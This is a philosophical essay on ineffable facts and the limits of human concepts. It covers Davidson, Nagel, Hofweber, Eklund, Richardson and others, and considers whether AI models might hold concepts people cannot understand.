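But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it, because a mechanical method by definition requires no insight. Suppose someone ran a language model by hand. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it produces. At ten seconds per operation, a single word would take more than 60,000 years. Deutsch can ignore the time, since he is concerned with what is possible in principle. Even so, the person would end up with the model's answer without having learned any of the concepts the model used to reach it.

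The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Searle wanted to show that computers do not understand language. Many philosophers think he failed, because the whole system of man and rules might understand Chinese, but they generally agree that the man does not.

Deutsch insists that prediction differs from explanation. He imagines dominoes arranged so that whether one domino falls depends on a fact about prime numbers. Someone could trace every collision and correctly predict that the domino will stay standing, without learning that prime numbers are the reason. He also tells Naval that the mathematician David Hilbert wrote down Einstein's equations for gravity after hearing Einstein lecture, but did not understand them.

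Deutsch's step from universal computation to universal explanation therefore depends on his claim that any other barrier would make the world inexplicable. That claim seems wrong. An explanation that only aliens could follow would still be an explanation, and bees' inability to understand the economic crisis in Greece does not make it supernatural. Deutsch argues more convincingly that anyone stuck on a problem could blame a realm that only superior beings understand, and that doing so would explain nothing. This is a good reason to keep working on a problem, but it is not evidence that people can solve it.

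People who simulate an alien mind can also see more than its output. They can stop the simulation partway through, change its inputs and examine its parts, much as scientists study anything else. They might learn the mind's concepts this way, but the universality of computation doesn't guarantee it.

### Limited memory and attention

Nobody has unlimited paper or time, and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is enough to put some of an advanced AI's explanations beyond us. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He grants that people with infinite time could in theory do what such a machine does, but says that in practice they are like a machine whose fixed memory is too small for the task.

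Writing things down helps people check brackets more than it helps them understand a proof. Someone checking brackets only needs to consider one symbol and one mark at a time, but to understand a proof they have to see how its parts fit together, and they can attend to only a few parts at once. People get around this by treating several things as one. For example, a student who once had to multiply out (a + b)² term by term comes to see it as a single expression. Some explanations may not break into pieces small enough for this to work. Such an explanation would still be only de facto ineffable by Hofweber's standard, which allows memory to vary, but that would be little help to someone who has to decide today whether to trust a machine.

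Yampolskiy also argues that accurate explanations may be too long to be useful. Suppose a neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. An explanation that cites the two most important facts omits the other ninety-eight, while one that lists all hundred facts and all the weights just reproduces the network. No compression method can shorten every string of N binary digits without losing information, because there are 2^N such strings and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. Yampolskiy infers from this that some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and shorter than the system that made them.

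The counting argument is correct, but it doesn't show that an AI's decisions are among the strings that cannot be shortened. A network that works well on new cases has presumably found some regularity, which people may be able to state briefly. Yampolskiy's conclusion that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable is too strong, since Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is exact and fits in a paragraph. Even an explanation that nobody can shorten may use only familiar concepts, as a list of the distances between grains of sand would.

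### How people learn new concepts

A person running a model by hand manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean. Whether tools can remove the limits on human thought depends partly on whether that person could come to understand the symbols. Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can gain a fundamentally new concept in this way or any other.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor reasoned that people learn a concept by guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. Someone learning the concept GREEN would have to guess that it applies to green things, which they could not do unless they already had the concept. Fodor concluded that people are born with all their basic concepts and can make new ones only by combining these. As Vlerick notes, this meant that even PROTON was innate if it could not be broken down into other concepts. Fodor added that nothing guarantees that our inborn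 concepts include those a true science would need. If he was right, notation can help people combine the concepts they have but can never give them new basic ones.

Vlerick finds it implausible that Aristotle was born with the makings of the concept PROTON. Vlerick is probably right, but Fodor knew that his own conclusion sounded odd, and answering his puzzle requires an account of how learning could work.

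The psychologist Susan Carey gave an account of how people form new concepts in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), and her main example is counting. She holds that infants can keep track of up to three or four individual objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but cannot represent exactly seven. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four, five" much like a nursery rhyme, but will hand over a random handful when asked for three toys. Over the next year or so, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually the child notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one more object, and applies this to the rest of the list, so that "seven" comes to mean exactly seven. Carey calls this process *bootstrapping*. The child first learns the words as placeholders, whose only meaning is their order, and gives them their full meaning later.

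Fodor objected that the child must already be able to think that the next word means one more in order to notice the pattern, so the child has the concepts this requires from the start. Lance Rips and colleagues argued in 2006 that what the child knows about the first few number words fits a list that repeats, like the days of the week, equally well, so something else must lead children to the right interpretation.

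Carey's account seems more plausible than the idea that people are born with every basic concept, even if it leaves part of the process unexplained. It also suggests an answer to McGinn's likely reply. A tool must end in something a person understands, but the person need not understand it at first and may come to do so by learning to use the tool. Boudry and colleagues describe something similar in physics, where one analogy can support another. Newton explained how planets orbit the sun by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Rutherford later used the solar system as a model of the atom.

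Bootstrapping, however, depends on what the learner can already represent. The child succeeds because the order of the words matches something the child can already notice about small groups of objects. A person could memorise an alien's notation and use it without error, but if nothing in it matched anything they could already represent, Carey's process could not begin.

### Whether notation is itself too narrow

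In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) suspects that our tools share our limits. He points out that all of human mathematics consists of finite sequences of symbols from a finite set. "1 + 1 = 2" is a sequence of five symbols, and a proof is a longer one. Speech has the same form, and our ancestors developed it for purposes such as talking around a campfire. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if this form were also enough to describe all of reality. An ant that described everything in terms of scent trails might also believe that scent trails were enough.

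He accepts that writing, computers and culture have enormously enlarged what people can do, but he worries that they may have extended existing abilities without adding new kinds of ability. He asks what mathematics would be like if proofs could be infinitely long, or spread over several dimensions so that nobody could arrange their symbols in a line.

Wolpert also argues statistically that every other species we can judge has failed to understand some feature of the world, so a simple rule of probability suggests that humans almost certainly fail too. But he judges the other species by whether they can understand human science, and humans pass that test automatically. The other species' failures are therefore little evidence that anything beyond human science is impossible for us to understand.

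Wolpert's argument about symbols is more interesting, but finite strings are less restrictive than they look. A few lines of text can prove something about infinitely many numbers, and logicians have written papers of ordinary length about infinitely long sentences. If Deutsch is right that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, then finite strings are enough to do it, and it is less of a coincidence that the ones humans use can describe the physical world. Wolpert admits that his own essay is a finite string, so by his argument it may leave out something important. He compares this to Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic always leaves some truths unproved, but that theorem has not stopped mathematicians from trusting their proofs.

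Even if Wolpert is right, current AI would not escape the limit he describes, because digital computers also work on finite strings of symbols. He also describes imaginary machines that could do more. The simplest could determine whether any given ordinary computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can do this for every program, and nobody knows how to build a machine that can.

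## Whether there can be facts that no human language can state

Wolpert suspects that strings of symbols are too narrow to describe all of reality. Philosophers of language have asked the more basic question of whether anyone could have reason to believe there are thoughts that no human language can express. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that at least the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense.

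### Recognizing an untranslatable language

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson held that different ways of thinking correspond to languages that nobody can translate into each other. A wholly alien way of thinking would therefore come with a language that nobody could translate into ours at all.

Suppose explorers meet creatures that make long, varied noises. To show that the noises are speech, the explorers would have to connect them with what the creatures see, want and believe. They might find, for instance, that one noise goes with rain and another with a request for water. Once they found such connections, they would have begun to translate. If they never found any, they would have no more reason to call the noises a language than to call birdsong one.

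Davidson thought this argument too quick on its own, because it comes close to defining a language as whatever we can translate, so he added an argument about truth. An alien way of thinking would presumably have to be largely true to be a rival to ours. But we explain what it takes for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concluded that we have no idea what it would mean for a sentence we could never translate to be true.

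Davidson also considered a chain of languages. Suppose people can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians say they can translate Plutonian, which people cannot. He asked how we could know that the Saturnians were really translating. We might have good evidence. Suppose a Plutonian hid an object and spoke to a Saturnian, who then walked straight to the hiding place. If this happened hundreds of times, it would be hard to deny that the Plutonian had said something. The same evidence would let people start translating Plutonian by matching its sounds to hiding places. So Davidson has a good case that nobody could recognize an *entirely* untranslatable language. But the Saturnians might add that they cannot put most of what the Plutonians discuss into English. People would have some reason to believe them if they had been reliable about the rest.

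Davidson also had doubts about partial failures. If a friend calls a passing ketch a "yawl", the friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl or may use the word differently. Davidson held that we can interpret people only by assuming that they are right about most things, and that no evidence clearly separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. This is a good reason not to treat every strange remark as a sign of strange concepts. It is a weaker reason to doubt speakers who agree with us about ordinary things like boats and say they also know of something they cannot explain to us.

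### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected that views like Davidson's make reality depend on human mental powers. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* gives a simple version of the thesis Nagel rejects: necessarily, if something exists, someone with mental powers like ours could conceive that it exists. Nagel called this a form of idealism, the family of views that give minds a central place in reality.

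Nagel imagined people whose mental age never passes nine. They could not grasp Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem, two examples given in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations* (Filcheva, 2017). Suppose nobody else existed, and one of these people suggested that there might be truths no one like him could ever understand. He would be right, and it would be strange to tell him that his suggestion made no sense. Nagel saw no reason to treat the suggestion differently when an ordinary adult makes it.

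If the nine-year-olds lived alongside adults, they would easily recognize the adults as speakers. They could follow what adults say about meals and the weather, and notice that adults sometimes discuss things they cannot follow. Most of the adults' language would translate into theirs, which is all that Davidson's argument requires, but some of it would not.

It is less clear that the nine-year-olds are limited in principle. Maxwell's equations describe how electric and magnetic fields change across space and time, and a child who can subtract and divide can work out a rate of change over a small step. Gödel's proof is a long series of small steps about arithmetic. Perhaps a nine-year-old with endless patience and paper could get through both. If so, these truths would be only de facto ineffable for them, like the distances between grains of sand. Nagel's example shows that a limited thinker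 can sensibly and correctly suspect that some truths are out of reach, but not that any truth needs a kind of thought the thinker lacks.

### More facts than sentences

One of Hofweber's arguments for ineffable facts needs no aliens, only counting:

1. A human language has finitely many words and finitely many ways of combining them, and each sentence has a finite length.
2. Someone could therefore put all its sentences in a single endless list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection *countable* if it fits in such a list.
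3. The real numbers, which include every endless decimal, are not countable.
4. For each real number *r*, it is a fact that *r* is a real number, and different numbers give different facts.
5. There are therefore more facts than sentences, and most of these facts have no sentence of their own.

The third step rests on the mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every decimal between 0 and 1. Given any list of these decimals, we can construct a new one whose *n*th digit is 5, unless the *n*th number on the list has 5 in that place, in which case it is 6. The new number differs from the *n*th number on the list in its *n*th digit, so it is not on the list.

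Hofweber considers the objection that one sentence can state different facts on different occasions. For example, what "I'll have another one of those" means depends on what the speaker is pointing at. But pointing doesn't help much with real numbers. He adds that the argument works however many facts people can state, because we can take a set *S* with more members than that, and for each member there is the fact that it belongs to *S*.

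The argument is sound, but it doesn't reveal a kind of fact that human languages can't state, because all the facts it identifies have the same familiar form. Anyone who understands "7 is a real number" understands what it would be for any other number to be one, and lacks only a name for it. Hofweber later sets the argument aside because his incommunicability test lets a helper supply names for objects. Any given real number could have a name in some language, even though no language could name them all.

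The counting argument also applies to digital computers. The finite strings they work on can be listed too, and adding memory does not change that. The argument therefore gives us no reason to think that a machine could state something that people cannot.

### Why thought should fit reality

Hofweber also asks why human thought should be able to represent every fact. Which facts there are is a separate matter from which facts people can represent. He thinks that if the two match exactly, there should be an explanation, and that without one we should expect there to be facts people cannot represent.

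If humans can represent every fact, one explanation might be that the world shaped our minds. Hofweber replies that this could explain why our thoughts are sometimes accurate, but not why they can cover every fact. Another explanation might be that our minds shaped the world, since people could be expected to represent everything that exists if they had somehow produced it. Hofweber calls this view *ontological idealism* and rejects it because electrons existed long before people did. The match could also be luck, if the world happens to be simple enough for us to represent, but nobody should count on that.

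Deutsch would offer a different explanation, that minds able to compute anything can explain anything. But the example of running a language model by hand suggests that a person can compute something without understanding it. So Hofweber's demand for an explanation is fair, and nobody has clearly met it. Still, a missing explanation is fairly weak evidence, since people could read and write for thousands of years before anyone could explain how the brain does it.

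### Objects, properties and structure

To work out what human thought might leave out, Hofweber starts with the simplest kind of sentence, which says that an object has a property, as in "Socrates is wise." People might be unable to state a fact with such a sentence because they cannot refer to the object, because they cannot express the property, or because the fact does not have this form.

A helper could supply names for objects that our language has no names for, and a lack of words for some properties may not be a serious limit either. An alien might teach us a predicate, such as Hofweber's example "is wallereanesfsa". People could then say that a certain rock is wallereanesfsa, and they might represent a fact even if they did not understand it. The alien could also supply a noun for the property, as "wisdom" names what wise people have, and the case would then be just like that of an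 unnamed object.

There must be a limit on which properties a helper can name. If snow is white, then every object has the odd property of *being such that snow is white*. A helper who could name any property could therefore state any fact indirectly. To prevent this, Hofweber would allow only some properties, such as those that distinguish one object in a world from another.

A missing kind of sentence is harder to add to a language than a missing word. In "The bridge fell because a bolt broke", the word "because" joins two whole sentences. People whose only sentences gave a property to an object, as in "Socrates is wise", could say that the bridge fell and that the bolt broke, but not that one explains the other. Human languages have "because" and various other forms, but Hofweber asks why we should assume that they have every form needed to state every fact.

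In *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, Hofweber (2021) calls the worry that human minds may be too limited to describe reality as a whole the "Dark Vision". Hofweber thinks facts would be beyond us in principle only if we lacked a form of sentence needed to state them. If we lacked only a name, someone could teach it to us, because our sentences would already have a place for it.

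But children have to learn to use "because", so lacking a form of thought does not prove that one could never acquire it. A structurally ineffable fact would require a form of thought that no teaching could give us. Hofweber has identified where such a limit would lie but has not shown that it exists.

Filcheva argues that there could not be facts that no human language can state. She says a truth must be about something, so she asks what a structurally ineffable truth, one whose structure we cannot grasp, would be about. Her first case is a truth about a familiar sort of thing, such as a physical object. Aliens write it as E\*\*\*\*B, where E names the object and the asterisks mark the structure we cannot grasp. We could still infer from this sentence that there is a physical object. Filcheva holds that we can make sense of this inference only if we can grasp the sentence's structure, so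 the structure is not ineffable.

Suppose instead that the truth is about something unlike any object, property or event we can think of. Filcheva asks whether anyone could say anything about it in an ordinary subject-predicate sentence. If so, it is an object in the broadest sense, and the first case applies again. If not, we cannot even call it "something", although a believer in such truths has just done so.

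The first half of her argument seems too quick, because people can draw a conclusion from a sentence without grasping its whole structure. If a reliable translator tells someone that a Hungarian sentence is true and contains a name for a mountain, they can infer that there is a mountain without knowing what else the sentence says or how it is put together. The second half shows that it is hard to describe the most extreme kind of alien fact without treating it as an object, but people could avoid the problem by supposing that alien facts concern familiar things.

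### What people mean by "every fact"

After making the case for ineffable facts, Hofweber argues against it. He says that all the arguments for such facts share an assumption about *propositions*, which are what people state when they say something true or false. The assumption, which he calls *externalism*, is that facts and propositions exist independently of us, and that a phrase such as "that snow is white" refers to one of them as a name refers to a person. He thinks that if externalism is correct, we should expect ineffable facts, and that they are probably hidden from us, outside a closed part of reality that we can represent.

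Hofweber defends the opposite view, *internalism*. In *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism*, he points out that someone who fears that their mother will reject them is not afraid of a proposition. The phrase "that their mother will reject them" specifies what they fear but does not seem to name a thing.

An externalist can reply that if John said that snow is white, then he said something, so there must be a thing that he said. Hofweber answers that if his daughter wants a unicorn, then she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. He concludes that "something" has two uses. Sometimes it makes a claim about what exists. At other times it only lets people leave out a detail, so that "she wants something" amounts to "she wants a unicorn, or she wants a bicycle, or she wants an assistant", and so on through every phrase in the language that fits.

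The word "everything" also has two uses. In the first, "everything exists" is true, because all the things there are exist. In the second, "everything exists" stands for a very long list of statements joined by "and". It is false in this use because one of those statements is that Santa Claus exists.

If "every fact" works in the second way, the claim that people can state every fact means that if it is a fact that snow is white, people can state that snow is white, and so on for every sentence in our language. Each of these conditionals is true, since the sentence that picks out the fact also states it. On this reading, people can state every fact, so no facts are ineffable.

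Hofweber has to add something for facts about objects that nobody has named. John might point at an object and say that it is pink. The full claim is therefore that, for any objects whatever, people can state each fact that a sentence of their language would express if its pronouns stood for those objects. In symbols, where *p* runs through the sentences of the language and the *x*s stand for any objects:

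∀x₁, x₂, … ⋀ (people can state that p[x₁, x₂, …])

The large ∧ joins all these statements with "and". This also deals with the real numbers, because "x is a real number" covers all of them.

Hofweber calls the resulting view *conceptual idealism*. On this view, the range of possible facts depends on us, because it cannot go beyond what people can in principle represent. Aliens or gods might be superior to us in many ways, but they could not represent any fact that we cannot. Which facts are true does not generally depend on us. Dinosaurs, for example, would have existed even if people never had.

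Hofweber admits that this can look like a trick. He compares it with a man who claims to own everything and explains that by "everything" he means only his own things. He says this man restricts the word, while internalism describes how people ordinarily use it. He also considers a version of the question that doesn't mention facts, which is whether aliens could write true sentences that nobody could translate. He replies that a true sentence must have a content and that, if internalism is right, people can state any content there is, so marks that nobody could translate even in principle would have no content. His conclusion is close to Davidson's, but he bases it on how "that" and "everything" work in English, which he regards as a largely empirical question.

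Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds suggests a problem with this reassurance. If their language works like ours, they can repeat Hofweber's argument word for word, and the sentence "we can state every fact" will be true in their language. Yet adults know facts about electromagnetism that the children do not. A group can therefore say this sentence truly and still be limited in the way Nagel had in mind. Hofweber considers aliens who look down on us, and replies that we could not truly report them as thinking that humans miss some facts. That may be correct, but the nine-year-olds could say the same about the adults. Internalism may stop us from describing our limits as missing facts, but leave those limits in place.

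### Alien languages

The philosopher Matti Eklund asks about languages rather than facts. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *Alien Structure* (2024) begins with an explorer who meets aliens as advanced as we are. Their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and its words belong to quite different categories. After the aliens learn our language, they find it incredible that reality could contain what would make our sentences true.

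An *alien language* has kinds of expression, or ways of combining them, that no human language has. Many strange languages are not alien in this sense. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund discusses a language imagined by the writer Jorge Luis Borges, which has no noun for the moon and instead uses a verb, roughly "to moon". To say that the moon rose above the river, a speaker says something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned." This language isn't alien, because it relies on verbs, which we already have.

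Eklund's main reason for thinking such languages are possible is that it would be a miracle if the languages familiar to us included every possible kind. This applies Hofweber's demand for an explanation to grammar, but Eklund has less to show. He needs only the possibility of such a language, which could exist even if nothing in reality matched the language.

Eklund argues that people can discuss an alien language in English even if English cannot present what that language presents, because *describing* a language differs from *presenting* what it presents. People can describe an alien language in English, for instance by saying that its words stand for something other than objects. To present what it presents, they would need true sentences whose structure matches the structure of what those sentences are about.

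In one of his examples, "There are no dinosaurs" and "the number of dinosaurs is zero" are arguably true because of the same facts, but the second makes it sound as though the world also contains a number. In another, someone uses the single letter "A" to mean that Socrates is wise. The letter means the same thing as the sentence "Socrates is wise", but only the sentence shows that an object has a property.

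### Borrowing an alien word

Humans could try to borrow words from an alien language. Suppose angels speak such a language and use the word "flurg". We could let F refer to whatever the angels refer to with "flurg". Similarly, people often use words they cannot fully explain, relying on others who can. Eklund accepts that F might refer to the right thing, but says it would not represent that thing in the same way as the angels' word does.

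Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that a borrowed word can represent it in the same way too. He returns to the letter "A". Let the crossbar stand for Socrates, let the upside-down V stand for being wise, and let joining them mean that Socrates is wise. The letter now has the same two-part structure as the sentence. Mathematicians call this kind of match a *homomorphism*. If *h* translates parts of the letter into words, ∗ joins the parts of the letter and ∘ joins words, then

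h(crossbar ∗ upside-down V) = h(crossbar) ∘ h(upside-down V) = "Socrates" ∘ "is wise".

A symbol's appearance therefore doesn't matter, and people could give one of their own symbols the same structure as an alien one.

An alien symbol might also have a logical form unlike any in our languages, in which case Richardson cannot write down the translation. He proposes that we simply stipulate that F has a logical form that preserves whatever makes the alien word a good match for reality. He admits that people may never be able to do this in practice, but sees no reason why it would be impossible in principle.

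This second proposal is much less convincing. A sentence's logical form licenses certain inferences. From "the bridge fell because a bolt broke", we can infer that a bolt broke. Someone who merely announces that F has the same form as an angelic sentence still doesn't know what follows from F. They have picked out a form but can't use it, which looks more like what Eklund calls describing than presenting.

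Richardson grants that something would be missing, but he thinks the gap would be in the speaker's mind. On his account, a person understands a sentence *directly* if hearing it makes them think the thought it expresses, and *indirectly* if they know, believe or perceive that it has a certain meaning. People could know that F refers to whatever the angels call "flurg", but they might be unable to think what an angel thinks on hearing the word. Eklund similarly points out that someone whose language has no questions could repeat "Is it raining?" perfectly without ever asking anything.

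Richardson therefore redefines an alien language as one that people could directly understand as a whole only by using mental resources not used to understand human languages, or by using familiar resources in a fundamentally different way. People might already have the resources an alien language requires. If understanding a language required thinking in mental images, and understanding human languages does not, that language would be alien even though many people can form images. An alien language might also contain familiar parts. Its speakers might join ordinary sentences A and B with a connective ⊓ that we cannot directly understand, so A ⊓ B would be alien to us even though A and B were not.

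Indirect understanding can be very limited. Richardson compares it with knowing what "water" means without knowing any chemistry, but people who know no chemistry can still recognize water. Someone who has only picked up the word "flurg" from others might not be able to tell whether anything is flurg.

Richardson's answer also leaves room for ineffable facts. A borrowed word can refer to a thing because other people take the word up, or because a chain of causes connects it to the thing. But thoughts are private, and people cannot give themselves a thought by announcing that they have it. He therefore holds that human languages can represent anything that any language can, while human *minds* may be unable to represent some of it.

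### A machine that speaks our language

Davidson's explorers had to work out whether they were hearing a language at all. People don't have this problem with a language model, because it produces English they can read and check. A model with a concept that humans cannot form would be more like an adult among Nagel's nine-year-olds. People would easily understand it on most subjects, but possibly not on all.

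Eklund's distinction applies well to the internal state of such a model. A complete list of the model's activations would describe that state without presenting whatever the state represents.

People could nevertheless give it a name. In *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, Pruss (2025) imagines that Alice is thinking of exactly one fact, and stipulates that the sentence "Xyzzies" states that fact. Some new words can be defined with old ones alone, as when mathematicians define "continuous" using "limit". Others, including a name for a pattern in a network, depend on something outside language, such as pointing. Pruss notes that naming fails if a thinker can think of one fact only while thinking of others, and we cannot tell them apart. A network might pose the same problem if several patterns always occurred together, though researchers can change the network's activations and see whether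 one pattern occurs without the others.

Suppose a model inspects metal parts and calls some of them "flurg", but nobody, including the model, can define the word. Engineers could still say that part 12 is flurg and test whether flurg parts break sooner than others. If 95 of 100 flurg parts crack within a month and only 3 of 100 other parts do, the engineers have learned something useful by using the word. They can state and check claims about flurg parts even though they understand the word only indirectly.

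The engineers would also be unusually dependent on the model. People who use a chemist's word without understanding it can ask another chemist, but if only one model can tell which parts are flurg, the engineers need that model whenever they apply the word to a new part. If an update changed how the model used the word, they might find out only when their predictions began to fail.

A model of this kind would also be the first real candidate for the helper in Hofweber's incommunicability test, who has the concept and speaks our language. If the model explained "flurg" successfully, that would prove that the concept was never beyond us, but a failure would prove much less. The explanation might be too long for anyone to follow, or the model might produce fluent English without being able to report accurately what its internal patterns represent.

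## Questions that people cannot ask or do not think to ask

People who hear a model call a part "flurg" can ask what the word means. But there are many other things they don't know and don't ask about, either because they lack the concepts to form the question or because nobody has thought of it.

### What it takes to ask a question

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, answers that people direct their research at a question, not at the unknown fact itself. He draws on the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, and argues that a person is consciously ignorant of something only if five conditions hold:

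1. The person is aware of the question and understands it.
2. The person does not know a correct answer.
3. The question has a correct answer.
4. The person believes that they do not know it.
5. The person believes that the question has a correct answer.

Columbus asked how far Japan was from the Canary Islands and thought he knew the answer, but the true distance is almost five times his figure, so he was ignorant without knowing it. Newton did not know how light waves travel, but he thought the question had no correct answer. Nobody today is ignorant of why yellow bile causes warm diseases, because it doesn't cause them.

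The question about bile has a false *presupposition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Belnap and Steel (1976) defined a question's presuppositions as the statements that must be true for the question to have a true answer. People may spend years on a question that has no true answer because they accept a false presupposition, or they may ignore a good question because they reject a true one, as Newton did.

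Someone who asks a question needs some idea of what would count as an answer. "Someone over three inches tall" is true of the US president in 1978, but most theorists would say that it does not answer the question "Who was president?" The person asking need not have a particular answer in mind, though. In a 1962 essay, Bromberger imagined prison guards who cannot work out how an escaped prisoner got rid of the dirt from his tunnel. They understand the question, but they see a decisive objection to every answer they think of. Bromberger called this a *p-predicament*. Guards at another prison, who can see that the dirt went either into the moat or onto the garden, are only missing a piece of information.

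A person is in a *b-predicament* when they cannot conceive of the correct answer to their question. The nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier wanted to know why Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and he looked for an undiscovered planet whose gravity would explain it. The correct explanation was general relativity, which nobody had yet formulated. Le Verrier could state his question but not its answer, and he could not tell that he was in a b-predicament because an undiscovered planet seemed a good explanation.

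People cannot ask some questions until they have the right concepts. Wilholt's example is "What force makes the planets stay on their orbital paths?" Aristotle's followers held that heavenly bodies move in circles by nature. They arguably had no concept of force that would let them state the question, and they would have found it as misguided as a modern physicist finds the question of what force keeps a baseball moving after it leaves the pitcher's hand. The question of how many legs a mayfly has is different. Aristotle's *History of Animals* gives the answer as four, so a reader who trusted it would have had no reason to wonder. But that reader understood the question and could have answered it by catching a mayfly and counting its six legs.

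Wilholt argues that scientists arrive at new concepts by pursuing questions they can already state. Galileo asked what happens when a heavy body and a lighter one are joined in mid-air as they fall. If heavier bodies fall faster, the lighter body should hold the heavier one back, yet the two together are heavier than either and should fall faster than both. An Aristotelian could have followed this argument and seen that something was wrong. Einstein asked what he would see if he chased a beam of light, and Niels Bohr asked why the electron in a hydrogen atom does not spiral into the nucleus. Each of these questions was stated in the old concepts and led to new concepts, which made further questions possible.

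### Integers that never meet a fraction

Such a route may not always exist. Hofweber illustrates this by imagining that the integers can talk about their own world, but the example works just as well with people who speak a very limited language. Their language has a name for every whole number, positive, negative or zero. It has signs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and equality, and words for "and", "or" and "not". It has no sign for division, and no way to say "some number" or "every number".

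These people can ask "What is (7 × 8) − 60?" and answer it by replacing 7 × 8 with 56, then 56 − 60 with −4. Every such question has finitely many operations, and each one turns two integers into another integer, so the answer is always an integer, which they can name. They can also ask whether 2 × 3 = 7 and find out by calculating. Hofweber calls this *question-answer completeness*, meaning that anyone who can state a question can also state its answer.

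The integers are *closed* under addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not every collection of numbers is. People who could subtract but could name only 0, 1, 2 and so on would soon ask "What is 4 − 7?" and find that they had no name for the answer.

Suppose that reality also contains all the fractions, with infinitely many of them between any two integers. The people in the example will never come across one, because none of their calculations leads to a fraction and no question they can state has one as its answer. They will conclude that only integers exist.

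Division would let them ask, for the first time, a question without an integer answer, such as "What is 1 ÷ 2?" Since every fraction is one integer divided by another, they could then ask a question whose answer is any given fraction.

Adding the single number ½ would help less. As Hofweber notes in his essay for Oxford University Press, it would let them reach more numbers but not all of them. They could multiply ½ by itself to get ¼, and multiply that by 3 to get ¾. But everything they reached would have the form m/2ᵏ, where m is an integer and k is a whole number that is not negative, because adding, subtracting or multiplying two such numbers gives another:

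m/2ᵏ ± n/2ʲ = (m·2ʲ ± n·2ᵏ)/2ᵏ⁺ʲ  and  m/2ᵏ × n/2ʲ = mn/2ᵏ⁺ʲ

They would never reach ⅓. If ⅓ equaled m/2ᵏ, then 2ᵏ would equal 3m, but no power of 2 is a multiple of 3. They would have discovered infinitely many new numbers and would again have an answer to every question they could state, so overcoming one limit would not show them that no others remained.

A reader of Hofweber's essay objected that anyone who can multiply can work out how to divide. That requires asking which number, multiplied by 2, gives 1. This question contains an unknown, and Hofweber deliberately leaves unknowns out of the language. If he allowed them, people would notice that x + x = 4 has a solution while x + x = 1 seems to have none. They might accept this, or they might suspect that some numbers were missing.

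They could even construct the missing numbers. Mathematicians can define a fraction as a pair of integers (a, b), where b is not 0, and count (a, b) and (c, d) as the same fraction when a × d = b × c. By this rule, (1, 2) and (2, 4) are both one half. Human languages have unknowns, pairs and words like "some", which Hofweber's integers lack, so people have ways to get past this kind of boundary. There could still be a boundary that people cannot get past in these ways, but the example gives no reason to believe in one.

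### Facts that would never come up

Hofweber (2016), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, suggests that the facts people can represent may be like the integers among the fractions. Adding or multiplying integers always gives another integer. Relations such as causing and explaining would be similar, in that people could represent the cause of any event they could represent, and the explanation of any fact. All these facts together would still be only part of what is true. This is the *sub-algebra hypothesis*, named after the mathematical term for a closed part of a larger system.

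Hofweber proposes the sub-algebra hypothesis to explain why people never seem to come across ineffable facts, even though there may be a great many of them if his arguments are sound. He imagines a creature that can represent only things whose English names begin with the letter "b". It would constantly see things it had no concept for, and most of its scientific questions would have answers it could not state. People, by contrast, do not open a door and find something that no concept fits. The hypothesis would explain this, because looking for causes and explanations would only ever lead people from one fact they can represent to another. Hofweber adds that a closed system of this kind would be stable, because only a mind that kept running into gaps would be under pressure to develop further.

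He admits that people don't have full question-answer completeness. If there are ineffable facts, we can ask what they all are but cannot state the answer. He claims only that we can state the answers to nearly all ordinary questions, even when we have no way to find out which answer is right.

If Hofweber is right, ineffable facts make no difference to *local* questions, such as why a car won't start or what killed the dinosaurs, but they matter for *global* questions about the whole of reality, such as whether everything is material. People can state the answers, "yes" and "no", but they might choose the wrong one because every fact they can think of supports it. Likewise, the people in the number example would say that everything is an integer. Hofweber concludes that we should be modest about metaphysics and about the parts of science that concern reality as a whole, but can carry on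 as before with everything else.

People can run into the limits of their concepts, though, as Le Verrier did. The sign was an ordinary scientific question that nobody at the time could answer correctly. A permanent limit might look the same. McGinn thinks consciousness is an example, because he thinks we can state the problem but could never grasp the solution. If he is right, some facts are beyond us, but what we can represent is not closed under explanation, so the sub-algebra hypothesis is false as Hofweber states it.

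### Whether anyone could have evidence of a hidden limit

If the sub-algebra hypothesis is true, people's experience is the same as it would be if they could represent everything, so the hypothesis can look like the suggestion that a room is full of invisible people. Hofweber replies that we have reasons to believe in ineffable facts, such as the comparison with squirrels, but no reason to believe in invisible people.

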